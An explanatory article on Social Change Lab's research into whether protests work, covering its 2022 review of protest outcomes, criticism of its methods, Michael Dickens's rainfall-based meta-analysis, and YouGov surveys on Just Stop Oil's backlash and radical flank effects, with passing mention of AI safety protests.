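# Social Change Lab's research on protest outcomes and its use in debates about AI safety protests

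## Social Change Lab and its 2022 review of what protests achieve

Social Change Lab is a non-profit research group in London that studies whether protests and social movements achieve their aims, and what distinguishes the successful ones. It first studied climate and animal campaigns in Western democracies. In 2022 its founder, James Özden, and its research manager, Sam Glover, reviewed the academic literature on protest outcomes to inform activists and the philanthropists who might fund them. In the newer debate over whether people who fear advanced AI should protest against its development, both sides have used the review's findings. Such protests barely existed when the review came out.

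### The group

Özden was an activist before he began researching protest. According to InfluenceWatch's *Social Change Lab*, a critical profile on a conservative-run American website, he joined Animal Rebellion, a British group that uses civil disobedience against animal farming, in 2019. At the same time he sat on the strategy team of Extinction Rebellion, the climate group known for mass blockades in London. According to his biography at Faunalytics, an animal-advocacy research organisation, he then completed the Charity Entrepreneurship Incubation Program, which trains people to launch non-profits. InfluenceWatch dates the founding of Social Change Lab to November 2021, and Sinclair's *James Ozden*, an interview for the *Morning Star*, also gives 2021. The group launched publicly on 28 March 2022, when Özden and Glover's *Initial research on social movements & protest* (2022) introduced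 it as a new effective altruist research project.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and arithmetic to work out where money and effort do the most good. Its influence shows in the group's founding question of whether a pound given to a protest movement does more good than one given to a conventional charity. The launch post also named existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, as a more speculative area where protest might help. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to pledge part of their income, describes the group's approach as reasonably promising in its listing, *Social Change Lab*, but offers no further information on its cost-effectiveness.

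The EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker inside the same movement, covered the group's expenses until July 2022. 360Giving's *Social Change Lab Ltd*, a page of grant data that British funders publish themselves, lists three later awards from other funders, made between January 2025 and March 2026 and worth £79,500 in total: £45,000 from the Brian Mercer Trust, and £25,000 and £9,500 from the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust. The page would omit grants from funders who do not publish their data this way, so the total is a minimum.

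Özden stepped down as director in September 2023 to take an advisory role and a job at Mobius, a family philanthropy. Mabli Jones, previously deputy director of the charity Asylum Matters, succeeded him. Markus Ostarek, Cathy Rogers, Robin Wells and Sam Nadel wrote the group's latest study, *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (2026). Rogers is director of research and development, according to Waging Nonviolence, a news site on protest movements. The four randomly assigned 3,493 British adults to read different texts about protest rights. Texts about successful protests raised by two percentage points the share of readers who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP, and the group now advises campaigners to lead with the message that protest works. Because the group gives such advice and its founder helped plan Extinction Rebellion's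 campaigns, it has a stake in what its research finds. This is not a reason to dismiss its numbers, but it is a reason to look closely at the rules it used to grade the evidence.

### How the review chose and graded studies

Protests tend to happen where opinion is already shifting, so if a town with a big march later votes differently from a town without one, the cause may be the march or the shift that was already under way. The review gives most weight to studies that try to address this problem with a natural experiment, in which a chance event outside the researchers' control takes the place of random assignment. Rain is the standard example. It keeps some marchers at home, so if wet and dry towns are otherwise alike, a later difference between their votes is evidence of the larger marches' effect.

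The other term to define is backfire, which here means that a protest reduces support for the protesters' own aims. A protest may make people dislike the protesters without backfiring. Harmful side effects do not count as backfire either. When a reader asked Özden whether a rise in murders after Black Lives Matter protests would qualify, another reader replied that a true backfire would be a frightened city voting to give the police more money.

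Özden and Glover ran keyword searches such as "protest outcomes" and "protest effectiveness" in Google Scholar and two AI-assisted tools, then looked at other publications by the academics they found. They also asked five academics for the key papers, which turned up three or four more. They excluded studies of attempts to topple governments, because they thought these differ too much from protest in a democracy, and protests from before the 1960s, though Özden called that boundary fuzzy. Most of the included papers concern movements from the 1990s onwards. Özden thought the field was small enough that they had covered the vast majority of papers that met their criteria. That may well be right for published work, but the search was not systematic, and without a fixed protocol nobody else can repeat it to check.

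The two reviewers then rated their confidence in each claim by counting the supporting studies that both judged methodologically robust. Up to two supporting studies, or mixed evidence, meant low confidence; three to six meant medium; seven or more meant strong. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* reports moderate evidence for effects on public opinion, public discourse and voting, and more mixed evidence for effects on policy. The effect sizes below come from the review and the wider report that followed it.

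| Outcome | Reported effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Shifts of 2–5% in the review; 1–6 percentage points across four movements in the wider report | Moderate |
| Public opinion | Shifts of 2–10% | Moderate |
| Public discourse | Interest in ideas that Black Lives Matter put forward, up to ten times the pre-protest level and still raised a year later | Moderate |
| Policy and policymakers | No single figure; depends heavily on political structures and existing opinion | Mixed |

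Özden and Glover called the effects on opinion and voting somewhat small but politically significant, and a two-point shift can decide a close election. The top of the opinion range is less typical than it looks, since the Climate Advocacy Lab's summary of their work for campaigners describes solid evidence only for small changes, of about 2–5% of the population.

Among the studies on policymakers that Özden cited was an experiment by Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in which Belgian members of parliament saw news items about protests. Those who saw them moved towards the protesters' position, and towards saying they would act, by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, as Özden read it off a graph. He described this as an increase of around 4%. That is 4% of the length of the scale, not 4% of politicians changing their minds, and a stated intention to act may not lead to a law.

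The review also left open whether protest changes political attitudes or amplifies preferences people already hold, because the studies disagree. If protest mainly amplifies existing preferences, a movement with a sympathetic but quiet public has far more to gain from marching than one whose cause is unknown or unpopular.

### What the wider report added

In July 2022 the group published a longer report, *Protest movements* (Özden and Glover, 2022), which combined the review with opinion polling, interviews and a cost-effectiveness estimate. Academics and movement experts said in interviews that large protests can credibly signal public opinion, which matters to policymaking. The policymakers interviewed were more sceptical, and some thought most protest movements have little impact. But they also identified a few that had changed British policy significantly, mainly on animal welfare and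 climate. The polling, on disruptive climate protests in Britain, found no backfire effect.

Social Change Lab's most noticed estimate was that Extinction Rebellion may have averted between 0.1 and 71 tonnes of CO2e for every pound spent on advocacy, with a median of 8. (CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, converts all greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) The cost per tonne would therefore be between about 1.4 pence and £10, or 12.5 pence at the median. Social Change Lab called the estimate its most uncertain finding and asked readers to treat it with caution.

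An estimate like this depends on how much of a change in opinion or law one credits to the campaign. As a sign of Extinction Rebellion's influence, the report cites YouGov polling in which the share of Britons naming the environment as the country's most important issue rose by perhaps ten points within months. Greta Thunberg's school strikes were under way in the same period, and one cannot tell from the polling how much each contributed. An earlier version of the estimate, also by Özden, had a median of 16 tonnes, twice the later figure. It made Extinction Rebellion seven times as cost-effective as the Clean Air Task Force, a highly rated climate charity, but the 90% interval ran from 0.2 to 18 times, so Extinction Rebellion could also have been much less cost-effective. The claim was sometimes repeated without this caution. By September 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, the *Chronicle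 of Philanthropy* had published an article defending disruptive protest that included Özden's view that Extinction Rebellion had given a higher return than that charity.

The report's stated scope matters to anyone using its numbers. It deals mostly with Western democracies and with large movements, defined as those with at least 1,000 people actively involved, whether by attending demonstrations, donating, going to meetings or in other ways. Within that group, it focuses on unusually influential movements rather than the median one, because the authors wanted to know what protests can achieve. They believed that most protest movements have little success, but argued that a few succeed on such a scale that funding many could still be worthwhile overall. Özden, in *How effective are protests?*, called protest "massively hits-based" for this reason, and the report estimates that the most impactful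 movements are at least ten times as cost-effective as an ordinary one.

The 2–5% figure therefore applies only to successful movements. Suppose, for illustration, that one movement in twenty shifts the vote by four points and the other nineteen have no effect. The expected effect of a new movement would then be 0.2 points. Making a forecast from the report's figures requires knowing what share of movements succeed, which Social Change Lab left for future work to estimate.

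### The argument over method

The group posted a summary of the report on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, and asked for criticism. A commenter named Jacob, who had spent about three hours on the material, replied that its methodological problems were so severe that he had not changed his mind at all. He objected to the polling, the confidence scores, and how the group chose movements and counted studies.

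The disagreement over the scores was the easiest to settle. The summary tables rated each answer from 1 to 5 for effect and again for confidence. The confidence scale also ran from 0 to 100%, with the low end labelled highly uncertain. Jacob pointed out that a low probability is not the same as uncertainty. With five possible answers, someone who knows nothing should give each of them 20%, and someone who gives an answer 1% is almost sure that it is wrong. Özden thought this was a quibble over wording and said that other readers had understood the tables. He explained that a score of 80% meant an 80% chance that the indicated answer was true. Jacob accepted this as standard practice with a faulty label, but recommended ordinary intervals instead, such as a range of percentage points held with 90% confidence. The clarification is useful mainly for interpreting the policy score. Social Change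 Lab was only 40–60% confident in its answer on policy, which is better than a random choice among five answers but leaves roughly an even chance that the answer was wrong.

Jacob objected to choosing movements that were "unusually influential" because influence is an outcome. A reviewer who selects movements for their influence and then measures their influence will find some, and on the most cynical reading Özden and Glover had dropped every study that found no effect. Özden flatly denied this, saying they had looked for all the papers that met their criteria, whatever the result. He said large and influential movements dominate the review because those are what academics study and can get published, while there is almost no research on the small protests that make up the majority. Jacob believed him. His answer clears the reviewers of cherry-picking, but their evidence still depended on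 which movements academics had chosen to study, and the reviewers could not correct for that however careful they were. Özden conceded that they could not claim a solid understanding of small protests.

The deepest disagreement was over how the review counted studies. Jacob gave the example of 1,000 studies of something that does not work. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, 5% of them would find an effect by chance. That would make 50 positive studies, when the review's rule required only seven for "strong" evidence. Özden replied that the review was badly worded and should have referred to the percentage of studies in favour, and he promised to correct it. Jacob then quoted the rule, with its fixed bands of 0–2, 3–6 and 7 or more, and asked which method the reviewers had actually used. Özden answered that they had used the percentage, and Jacob did not press the point further.

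The published grades don't seem to fit that answer. According to Özden, the voting claim had five robust studies behind it, four clearly positive and one positive in some settings and negligible in others. Under a percentage rule, four or five out of five should earn something near the top grade, but the claim got a moderate one, which is what a count of four or five would give. However, the rule also assigned low confidence to mixed evidence, so Jacob's imaginary treatment would presumably have received a low rating if its 950 failures were visible to the reviewers.

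Özden also argued that five positive results out of five were very unlikely to be luck. He calculated the probability as 0.05 to the fifth power, which he gave as 0.0003%. The correct value is about 0.00003%, or one in 3.2 million, so his error understated his case tenfold. If the mixed study is counted as a failure, the relevant probability is that of at least four false positives in five, which is about one in 33,000. Either probability would be strong evidence if these five studies were the only ones anyone had run.

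Özden acknowledged in the same reply that there was obviously some publication bias, and his sum has no place for it. Let every positive result reach print, and let only a fraction *q* of the null results do so. If protest had no effect on voting, the chance that any given published study is positive would then be

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*q*).

If journals publish every result, *q* is 1 and the formula gives Özden's 5%. If they publish one in ten null results, the chance that a published study is positive rises to 34%, and five out of five are positive about once in 200 times. If they publish one in a hundred, the chance is 84%, and all five are positive 42% of the time. If they publish no null results, every published study is positive, so five out of five carries no information.

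At a 5% false-positive rate, five false positives would take about 100 studies on average, and it is hard to believe that 95 teams studied protest and voting, found nothing and didn't publish, especially in such a small field. A more realistic worry is that researchers try several elections, outcomes or subgroups within a project and write up the one that worked. This raises the false-positive rate above 5% even if no study is missing. It also inflates the published effects, so protest might have a real effect on votes that is smaller than 2–5%. The multiplication also assumes that the five studies err independently, but the report's voting figures all come from natural experiments, which can share a flaw.

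Jacob ended up giving parts of the work somewhat more credence than before, but he still thought its conclusions were overconfident given its methods. Özden expected the research to shift a reader's view of protest by only a minor to moderate amount, because there were so few studies, and he offered to pay anyone willing to review it more thoroughly.

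## Michael Dickens's check of the review against rainfall studies

In April 2025, Michael Dickens published *Do Protests Work?*, a more thorough check of the 2022 review. He examined whether protests work and whether the best evidence supports Social Change Lab's conclusions. He put 90% credence on protests working in certain contexts. He judged that the review's summary claims hold up, although it had inferred causation from several weak studies. Dickens disclosed that he had donated in 2024 to PauseAI US, which organises protests calling for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, and that he would prefer to find that protests work. He published his code and a list of the changes he made to his method as he worked, so readers can look for signs that this preference affected the result.

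### Why he turned to rain

Most research on protest compares places that had protests with places that did not, so it cannot rule out that opinion was already shifting where people marched. Researchers can adjust for income or past votes, but not for differences they haven't measured. Dickens therefore excluded all observational studies. He also excluded laboratory experiments, because what people say after reading about a protest may not carry over to real life.

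Dickens excluded two of the five voting studies in the 2022 review. One tracked the long-run Republican vote in places where the Ku Klux Klan had a strong presence. The other covered protests and elections in 30 European countries and found no relationship overall but a significant one in Western Europe. Dickens distrusts results that become significant only in a subgroup. He kept the other three studies and added two that the review did not cover, on Earth Day and the 2017 Women's March.

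### The Tea Party rallies

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, applied the rainfall method to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held more than 500 rallies on 15 April 2009. They estimated each county's chance of rain on an April day, because rainy places may differ politically from dry ones. Among counties with a similar chance of rain, they compared those that got at least a tenth of an inch on the day of the rallies with those that did not. The sample had 588 counties in the first group and 2,170 in the second.

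On average, 0.16% of a county's population attended the rallies, and rain reduced this by 0.082 percentage points, or about half. Rain had no significant relationship with the 2008 election results, which is reassuring, since rain in 2009 cannot have affected them. But in the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives (which Dickens misdates to 2012), the Republican vote share was about 1.55 percentage points lower where it had rained, with a standard error of 0.69.

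Republican votes fell by 1.04% of the whole population, while 0.082% of the population stayed at home instead of protesting. That is 12 or 13 votes for each missing protester, so the effect cannot come only from the protesters' own votes. Democratic votes hardly changed, and Dickens infers that the rallies brought out more Republican voters without changing anyone's mind. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies also changed opinions, because in a survey weeks before the election, people in dry districts were about six percentage points more likely to strongly support the Tea Party.

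Neighbouring counties tend to get the same weather, so 2,758 counties provide far fewer than 2,758 independent observations. If voting trends also vary by region, rain and votes can correlate by chance. In simulations for the 2015 working paper *Spurious Weather Effects*, standard tests found an effect where none existed in up to 99% of cases.

A placebo test checks for such accidents by rerunning the analysis on dates when the protest could not have mattered. Madestam and colleagues used 627 April days between 1980 and 2008. On 3.7% of them, rain appeared to reduce the 2010 Republican vote share more than rain on the real day did, and on 9.1% the apparent effect was larger in either direction. Calculating the second figure from the standard error gives about 2.5%. Dickens noticed that the placebo results were a bit weaker than the originals. This matters for vote share, because 9.1% is above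 the usual 5% threshold for significance and implies a standard error nearer to 0.9 than 0.69. The evidence that rain affected attendance is much stronger, since only 1% of placebo dates gave a larger effect.

### Earth Day, the Women's March and the civil rights movement

Between 20 and 25 million Americans joined clean-ups, teach-ins and marches on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970. In *Every Day Is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) compared places by how unusual their rainfall was that day. In surveys from 1977 to 1993, people from the rainier places were less likely to want more environmental spending. The effect was strong among those who had been under 20 in 1970, and only 1% of placebo dates produced one as large. Rain on Earth Day also predicted more birth defects in the 1980s, and about 1.2% of placebo dates matched that result. Hungerman and Moorthy explain this by arguing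 that successful events led to cleaner communities. They also found more carbon monoxide in the rainier places, but Dickens thinks this may be a false positive, because carbon monoxide was the only one of five pollutants with a clear effect.

For all ages together, the effect on opinion was smaller, and it changed sign when Hungerman and Moorthy added further controls. With those controls, 36% of placebo dates gave a larger effect than Earth Day. There is also little direct evidence that rain kept people away. In a 1973 survey of about 1,300 young adults, only 48 reported demonstrating in 1970. The simplest analysis of the survey shows no link between rain and demonstrating, but most of the alternative analyses show a negative one. Hungerman and Moorthy call these results suggestive.

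Rain did not predict attendance at the Women's March, which drew three million people in January 2017. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women's March on the U.S. House Election*, instead used an algorithm to choose the best predictor from 50 weather variables. It picked temperature. Counties that were warmer than usual had smaller marches, which is surprising for January, but the link was strong, and temperatures on the same date in earlier years did not predict attendance in 2017. Larreboure and González estimate that 1,000 extra marchers, about the size of an average local march, raised the vote share of women and ethnic-minority candidates in 2018 by around 13 points, a very large effect for one march. Dickens saw no obvious flaw in the method but was wary of its complexity. He also found two slightly different versions of the main estimate in the paper, 12.95 and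 12.70.

The study of 1960s civil rights protests is Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020). Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of the violent protests only, and found that they backfired, reducing the Democrats' share of the white vote by 5.56 points (standard error 2.48). His evidence that nonviolent protests helped comes from comparing counties with similar populations. The 2022 review described this comparison as mimicking an experiment. Dickens disagreed, because protests may have been more common in counties already moving towards the Democrats.

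### The study that failed its placebo test

In *Weather to Protest*, Klein Teeselink and Melios used rainfall to estimate how the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests affected that year's presidential election. Most of the protests took place in the fortnight beginning 25 May. They repeated the analysis for nine other fortnights, and six gave statistically significant results. The estimate for the fortnight beginning 29 April, a month before the protests started, was almost as large as the one for the protest fortnight. The two economists suggested that this could be explained by wet weather persisting, so a place with a rainy April often has a rainy June.

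Dickens was not convinced, partly because he saw no such pattern in the Tea Party and Earth Day studies. But neither study's test would detect a wet spell that lasted for weeks. The Tea Party study took its placebo dates from earlier years, and in the Earth Day study, Hungerman and Moorthy held rain on other days constant when they compared days within April 1970. Even if Klein Teeselink and Melios are right about the weather, they lack evidence that the protests moved the votes, rather than something else about a wet spring. Dickens left their study out of his main analysis. Including it would have raised his average slightly, from 1.59 to 1.71 points, so he can't have excluded it to make protests look more effective.

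The 2022 review had cited this study as showing that one more percentage point of the population protesting raised the Democratic vote share by 5.6 points. Dickens found 3.3 points in the paper, but he had only a version revised in 2025 and thought the higher figure might come from an earlier one. The estimate also depends on the method. In their 2022 abstract, Klein Teeselink and Melios argued that conventional rainfall estimates overstate the effect about threefold. King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact* summarises a later version, which puts the Democratic gain at 1.2 to 1.8 points in counties with protests compared with similar counties without them. According to PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash*, this comparison assumes that voting in both groups of counties would have followed similar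 trends without the protests. Dickens had turned to rainfall studies to avoid relying on such assumptions.

By Dickens's standards, only one of the review's five voting studies, the one on the Tea Party, is good evidence that nonviolent protest wins votes. Özden had defended the review by multiplying the chances that each of the five was a false positive. That calculation is not valid if two of the studies were observational, a third failed its placebo test and a fourth applied its rainfall method only to violent protests.

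### Combining the results

Dickens averaged the studies with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between protests. His main vote-share estimate combined three of the studies and came to 1.59 points in the protesters' favour, with a standard error of 0.48.

| Protest | What the estimate measures | Points (standard error) | Place in the vote-share average |
|---|---|---|---|
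| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican share of the House vote | 1.55 (0.69) | Yes |
| Women's March, 2017 | Women candidates' share of the House vote | 2.48 (0.64) | Yes |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Share of people wanting more environmental spending | 0.90 (0.53) | Yes, as a stand-in for votes |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic share of the presidential vote | 2.7 (1.2) | No, because of the placebo test |
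| Violent civil rights protests, 1960s | Vote share among white voters | −5.56 (2.48) | No, because of the violence |

The average combines a party's vote, the vote for women of any party, and an opinion about public spending. The opinion measure, which covers all ages, is the least stable of the Earth Day results. When Dickens added the violent protests, the average fell to 1.06 with a standard error of 0.78, too uncertain to rule out zero. He defended keeping the two kinds of protest separate, arguing that experiments also suggest violence repels people and that the difference between their effects was statistically significant.

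Dickens also scaled two of the estimates incorrectly. The Tea Party estimate compares rain with no rain, whereas the other two studies measured weather on a continuous scale. To make them comparable, Dickens adopted a method from the statistician Andrew Gelman, which compares places whose weather differs by two standard deviations. This should give about 3.6 points for Earth Day, but the 0.90 in the table is the effect of half a standard deviation. He also halved the Women's March figure, which he took to be the effect of one standard deviation, when he should have doubled it. With both figures corrected, the same model gives an average of a little over 4 points and a standard error of about 2, so the true average could be much larger than 1.59 points, or close to zero.

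Dickens did not register his method in advance, and said he was learning how to do a meta-analysis as he wrote. His list of changes shows that he switched to the rescaled figures partway through, which made most of his results look statistically stronger. He also reported the unscaled version, 3.31 points with a standard error of 1.37. His average for votes gained per protester used only the Tea Party and the Women's March. It implied almost no chance that a nonviolent protest would lose votes, but Dickens warned against taking this too seriously, since two studies provide very little information about how much protests vary.

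Dickens could not test for publication bias in the usual way, by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, because there were too few studies and they were all about the same size, each covering most American counties. Instead, for each real study he added a hypothetical one with the same standard error and an effect of zero. The average fell from 1.59 to 0.80 points, with a standard error of 0.41. Adding as many zeros as real results halves an average almost automatically, so the significance tests are more informative than the fall itself. The halved average was only just statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.049, and his other averages were no longer significant.

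Dickens admitted that the exercise was artificial, because three clear successes alongside three equally precise failures would be a strange set of results. He also looked at a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, mostly of experiments in which people read about protests. Its published studies had larger effects than its unpublished ones (0.39 versus 0.22 standard deviations), but the difference disappeared once Orazani and colleagues accounted for features of the protests. This evidence doesn't show whether the rainfall studies have publication bias, or how much.

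All of these protests were large, nationwide and American. The method almost requires protests on this scale, because researchers need hundreds of counties to compare. A cause that draws large crowds across a country is also unlikely to be far from mainstream opinion, and Dickens thought that protests for a more radical position might be more likely to backfire. When a reader asked whether this left very little evidence about smaller protests, he agreed.

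### Other routes from rain to votes

The calculation of votes per protester assumes that rain on the day affected later votes only by keeping people away, an assumption called the exclusion restriction. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* argues that the popularity of weather as a research tool is evidence against this assumption. Researchers have used weather to study the effects of many different things, and each successful study implies another way for weather to affect outcomes, which the other studies must assume is absent. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 potential violations. Heather Sarsons's *Rainfall and Conflict* gives an example. Economists had argued that poor rains cause violence by lowering farm incomes, but Sarsons found that rain still predicted conflict in Indian districts downstream of dams, where incomes depend much less on rain.

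Placebo tests partly address this objection. If rain changed votes through farm incomes or road traffic, rain on other April days should change them too. Dickens cites both critics and considers the Earth Day study robust to their criticisms because rain predicted birth defects only when it fell on 22 April.

However, a placebo test cannot detect whether rain on the day of the protest affected votes in ways other than by reducing turnout. Madestam and colleagues name two possibilities. Rain may make a rally less inspiring for those who attend, and it may deter reporters. Local newspapers in rainy areas ran 20–25% fewer articles about the Tea Party that week, though smaller crowds could also explain this. If either possibility matters, the figure of 12 votes per protester is too high, because it attributes the whole effect to lower attendance. The 1.55-point difference between wet and dry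 counties would still show that a good rally day helped the movement, whether through attendance, mood or press coverage. Larreboure and González found no link between temperature and news coverage of the Women's March, and calculated that any effect of weather other than through turnout would have to be fairly strong to cancel out their result.

### How the review's claims fared

Dickens accepted the review's confidence ratings almost unchanged. He thought the two findings rated "strong" might deserve only "medium": that protest movements can have significant short-term effects, and that they can achieve their aims in North America and Western Europe. Both findings are about what protests can do, so a few good examples are enough to support them.

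Dickens called the review's range of 2–5% for votes fair as an optimistic expectation, citing natural experiments with shifts of 1.55 to 5.54 points. His table does not support the upper figure. The largest gain in votes there is 2.7 points, from the Black Lives Matter study he had rejected, and the number closest to 5.54 is the loss after violent protests. The Tea Party study supports the range better. Rain reduced attendance by about half and lowered the vote by 1.55 points, so if the effect is proportional to attendance, a full rally was worth about 3 points compared with none.

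Dickens explained in the comments that he was "maybe only 75%" confident in the meta-analysis's results, and that the rest of his 90% credence came from other, weaker evidence. An organiser from PauseAI US replied to him there, but Özden did not.

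## The Just Stop Oil surveys: backlash and support for moderate groups

Rainfall studies cannot measure the effect of a campaign in which a handful of people close a motorway, so Social Change Lab used opinion surveys. In 2022 it commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey the British public around the time of two waves of protest by Just Stop Oil, a group founded that year to demand that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. The spring surveys tested whether the protests reduced support for climate policy. The November survey tested whether the disruption changed support for Friends of the Earth, an environmental charity with much milder methods.

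### Spring 2022: unpopular protests and steady opinion

From 1 April, activists from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion blockaded refineries and oil depots and glued themselves to government buildings. YouGov surveyed 2,057 people on 29 March, before the protests, 2,030 on 9 April, and 2,160 on 19 April, when most of the protests were over. Each survey used a new sample, except for about 130 people in the third who had answered an earlier one, so the surveys can show changes in average opinion but not who changed their mind.

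Social Change Lab found that by 19 April, 56% of respondents opposed the protests and 18% supported them. Support was 34% among people who had voted Labour in 2019 and 5% among Conservative voters. But opinion on climate policy hardly changed. The survey asked about Just Stop Oil's goals without attributing them to the group, so respondents who disliked the group had no particular reason to rate the policies lower.

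| Measure | Change from 29 March to 19 April, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of taking part in climate activism | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Support for Just Stop Oil's goals | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Awareness of the harm from fossil fuels | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| Concern about climate change | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
| Agreement with arguments for keeping up oil and gas production | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.05 |

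The intervals are narrow. The largest fall in support for the goals within the interval is 0.03 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a scale where the average was 4.6. Sampling error alone is unlikely to have hidden a larger drop.

Only one measure appeared to change, which was willingness to take part in activism. The share of people who said they were likely to take part rose from 8.7% to 11.3%. Social Change Lab equated this rise with 1.7 million people by applying the 2.6-point increase to the whole population, including children. Among adults it would be nearer 1.4 million. The p-value was 0.02 before the researchers adjusted for testing five measures and 0.09 afterwards, so they called the result marginal. They had planned only two surveys, and commissioned a third when Just Stop Oil kept getting media coverage. The rise depends on that third survey, and the adjustment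 does not account for the decision to add it.

Other climate news could also have affected the results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a report on 4 April, and the government published its energy security strategy on 6 April. Social Change Lab argued that if these had caused the change, most of it should have come before the second survey. Willingness to contact an MP did rise between the first and second surveys, so the effect of the protests on it is hard to separate from that of the other news. Willingness to talk to friends and family rose between the second and third surveys, when the researchers knew of no other major climate event. This is some evidence that the protests had an effect, but it comes from one item in a list of six.

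A reader suggested that a few days might be too soon for a backlash to appear. Özden thought some sign of one would have appeared at the height of the disruption, but agreed that the surveys would have missed a backlash that developed weeks later. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) examined polling over the group's three years of protest. Public concern about climate change stayed high throughout, though only 16% of people in a 2023 survey viewed Just Stop Oil favourably. They concluded that the group had not turned the public against policies to reach net zero emissions. A large delayed backlash should have been visible in the national trend, although the trend cannot show what opinion would have been without the protests.

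### Whether social desirability could hide a backlash

Jacob, the critic of the 2022 review's scoring, also objected that the spring surveys could be distorted by social desirability bias, people's tendency to give pollsters answers that make them look good. Özden replied that this bias would be roughly the same in all three surveys, so comparing them would cancel it out. Jacob thought the protests themselves could change the bias by signaling that supporting climate action is respectable. Respondents might then overstate their support more in April than in March, which could hide a real fall.

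Özden pointed out that most of the public disapproved of the protests and that much of the press coverage was hostile. He thought any pressure on respondents should therefore have pushed their answers against the protesters. Jacob replied that a person can dislike the protesters and still feel obliged to say they support climate action. He did not claim to know the direction of the bias, and thought it could as easily have hidden a gain. He objected that nobody could work out the direction from the data.

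Jacob is right that comparing surveys over time removes only a constant bias. But to hide a substantial backlash, the bias would have had to grow in three weeks by almost exactly as much as true concern about climate change fell, and do the same for support for several policies. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that little changed. Özden himself gave the surveys the lowest weight of any evidence in the wider report.

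### The M25 blockades and the radical flank effect

A radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its more radical ones. It is positive if the moderates gain support because they look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they lose support because the public associates them with the radicals. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in work on the American civil rights movement. According to Waging Nonviolence, he studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Haines argued that the more radical organisations increased white donations to the moderate ones, rather than causing the white backlash that many people assume.

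In historical cases like this, it is hard to tell whether radical tactics helped the moderates or the moderates' success led to the radical tactics. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that activists may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention.

Social Change Lab was able to measure opinion before and after a Just Stop Oil campaign because it learned the dates in advance. From 7 to 11 November 2022, activists climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November and surveyed 1,415 of them again from 14 November. The researchers registered their analysis beforehand. Markus Ostarek, who analysed the data, published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024 with Brent Simpson,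 Cathy Rogers and Özden. Its title describes the protests as "linked to" increased support for moderate organisations, which is more cautious than "caused".

The questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, began with three policies: an end to exploration for new fossil fuels, an end to new oil and gas licences, and a state-funded home insulation programme. It then introduced the two groups with photographs and a sentence each, describing Just Stop Oil as organising protests such as blocking roads, and Friends of the Earth as using petitions, legal challenges and community organising. Respondents then reported, on a four-point scale, how much they had heard about each group's campaigns. They also rated, on seven-point scales, how much they supported each group and how similar they felt to its activists (which the researchers call "identification").

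For each person, the researchers subtracted the first answer from the second. They then fitted a line through the differences:

change in support for Friends of the Earth = *a* + *b* × (change in awareness of Just Stop Oil) + error.

Subtracting removes anything about a person that stays the same over the fortnight, such as being a lifelong environmentalist. The constant *a* accounts for any change shared by everyone, and the coefficient *b* shows whether people whose awareness rose more also warmed more to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab reported that they did, with a coefficient of 0.09 for support (standard error 0.03, p = 0.007) and 0.14 for identification (standard error 0.05, p = 0.004).

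These effects are small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, from 2.71 to 2.92. If the coefficients are in scale points and the relationship is entirely causal, this rise would add about 0.02 points to support for Friends of the Earth and 0.03 to identification with the group. The actual rises were 0.06 and 0.08, so increased awareness would account for only about a third of them.

Later users of the study have tended to quote a different number, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth's goals, which rose from 50.4% to 53.7% between the surveys. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents this rise as evidence of the radical flank effect. The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, and Just Stop Oil belonged to a network of groups that it has partly financed. But the whole rise cannot be attributed to the protests. COP27, the United Nations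 climate summit, ran from 6 to 18 November, and Social Change Lab accepted that coverage of it could explain the general increase in support. The evidence for a radical flank effect is the coefficient.

### What the awareness analysis can establish

The blockades were national news, so no part of the country could serve as an unexposed comparison group. The analysis instead relied on differences in people's awareness of Just Stop Oil, which was not randomly assigned. Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and perhaps also more that reflected well on Friends of the Earth.

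Social Change Lab reasonably replied that if general attention to climate news were behind the result, people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose should also have become more supportive of climate policy. Average support for the policies rose from 4.28 to 4.49, but it rose no faster among those people (the coefficient was −0.05, which was not significant, p = 0.19). This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't rule out a mixture, in which news from the summit raised support for the policies and irritation at the blockades lowered it among the same people.

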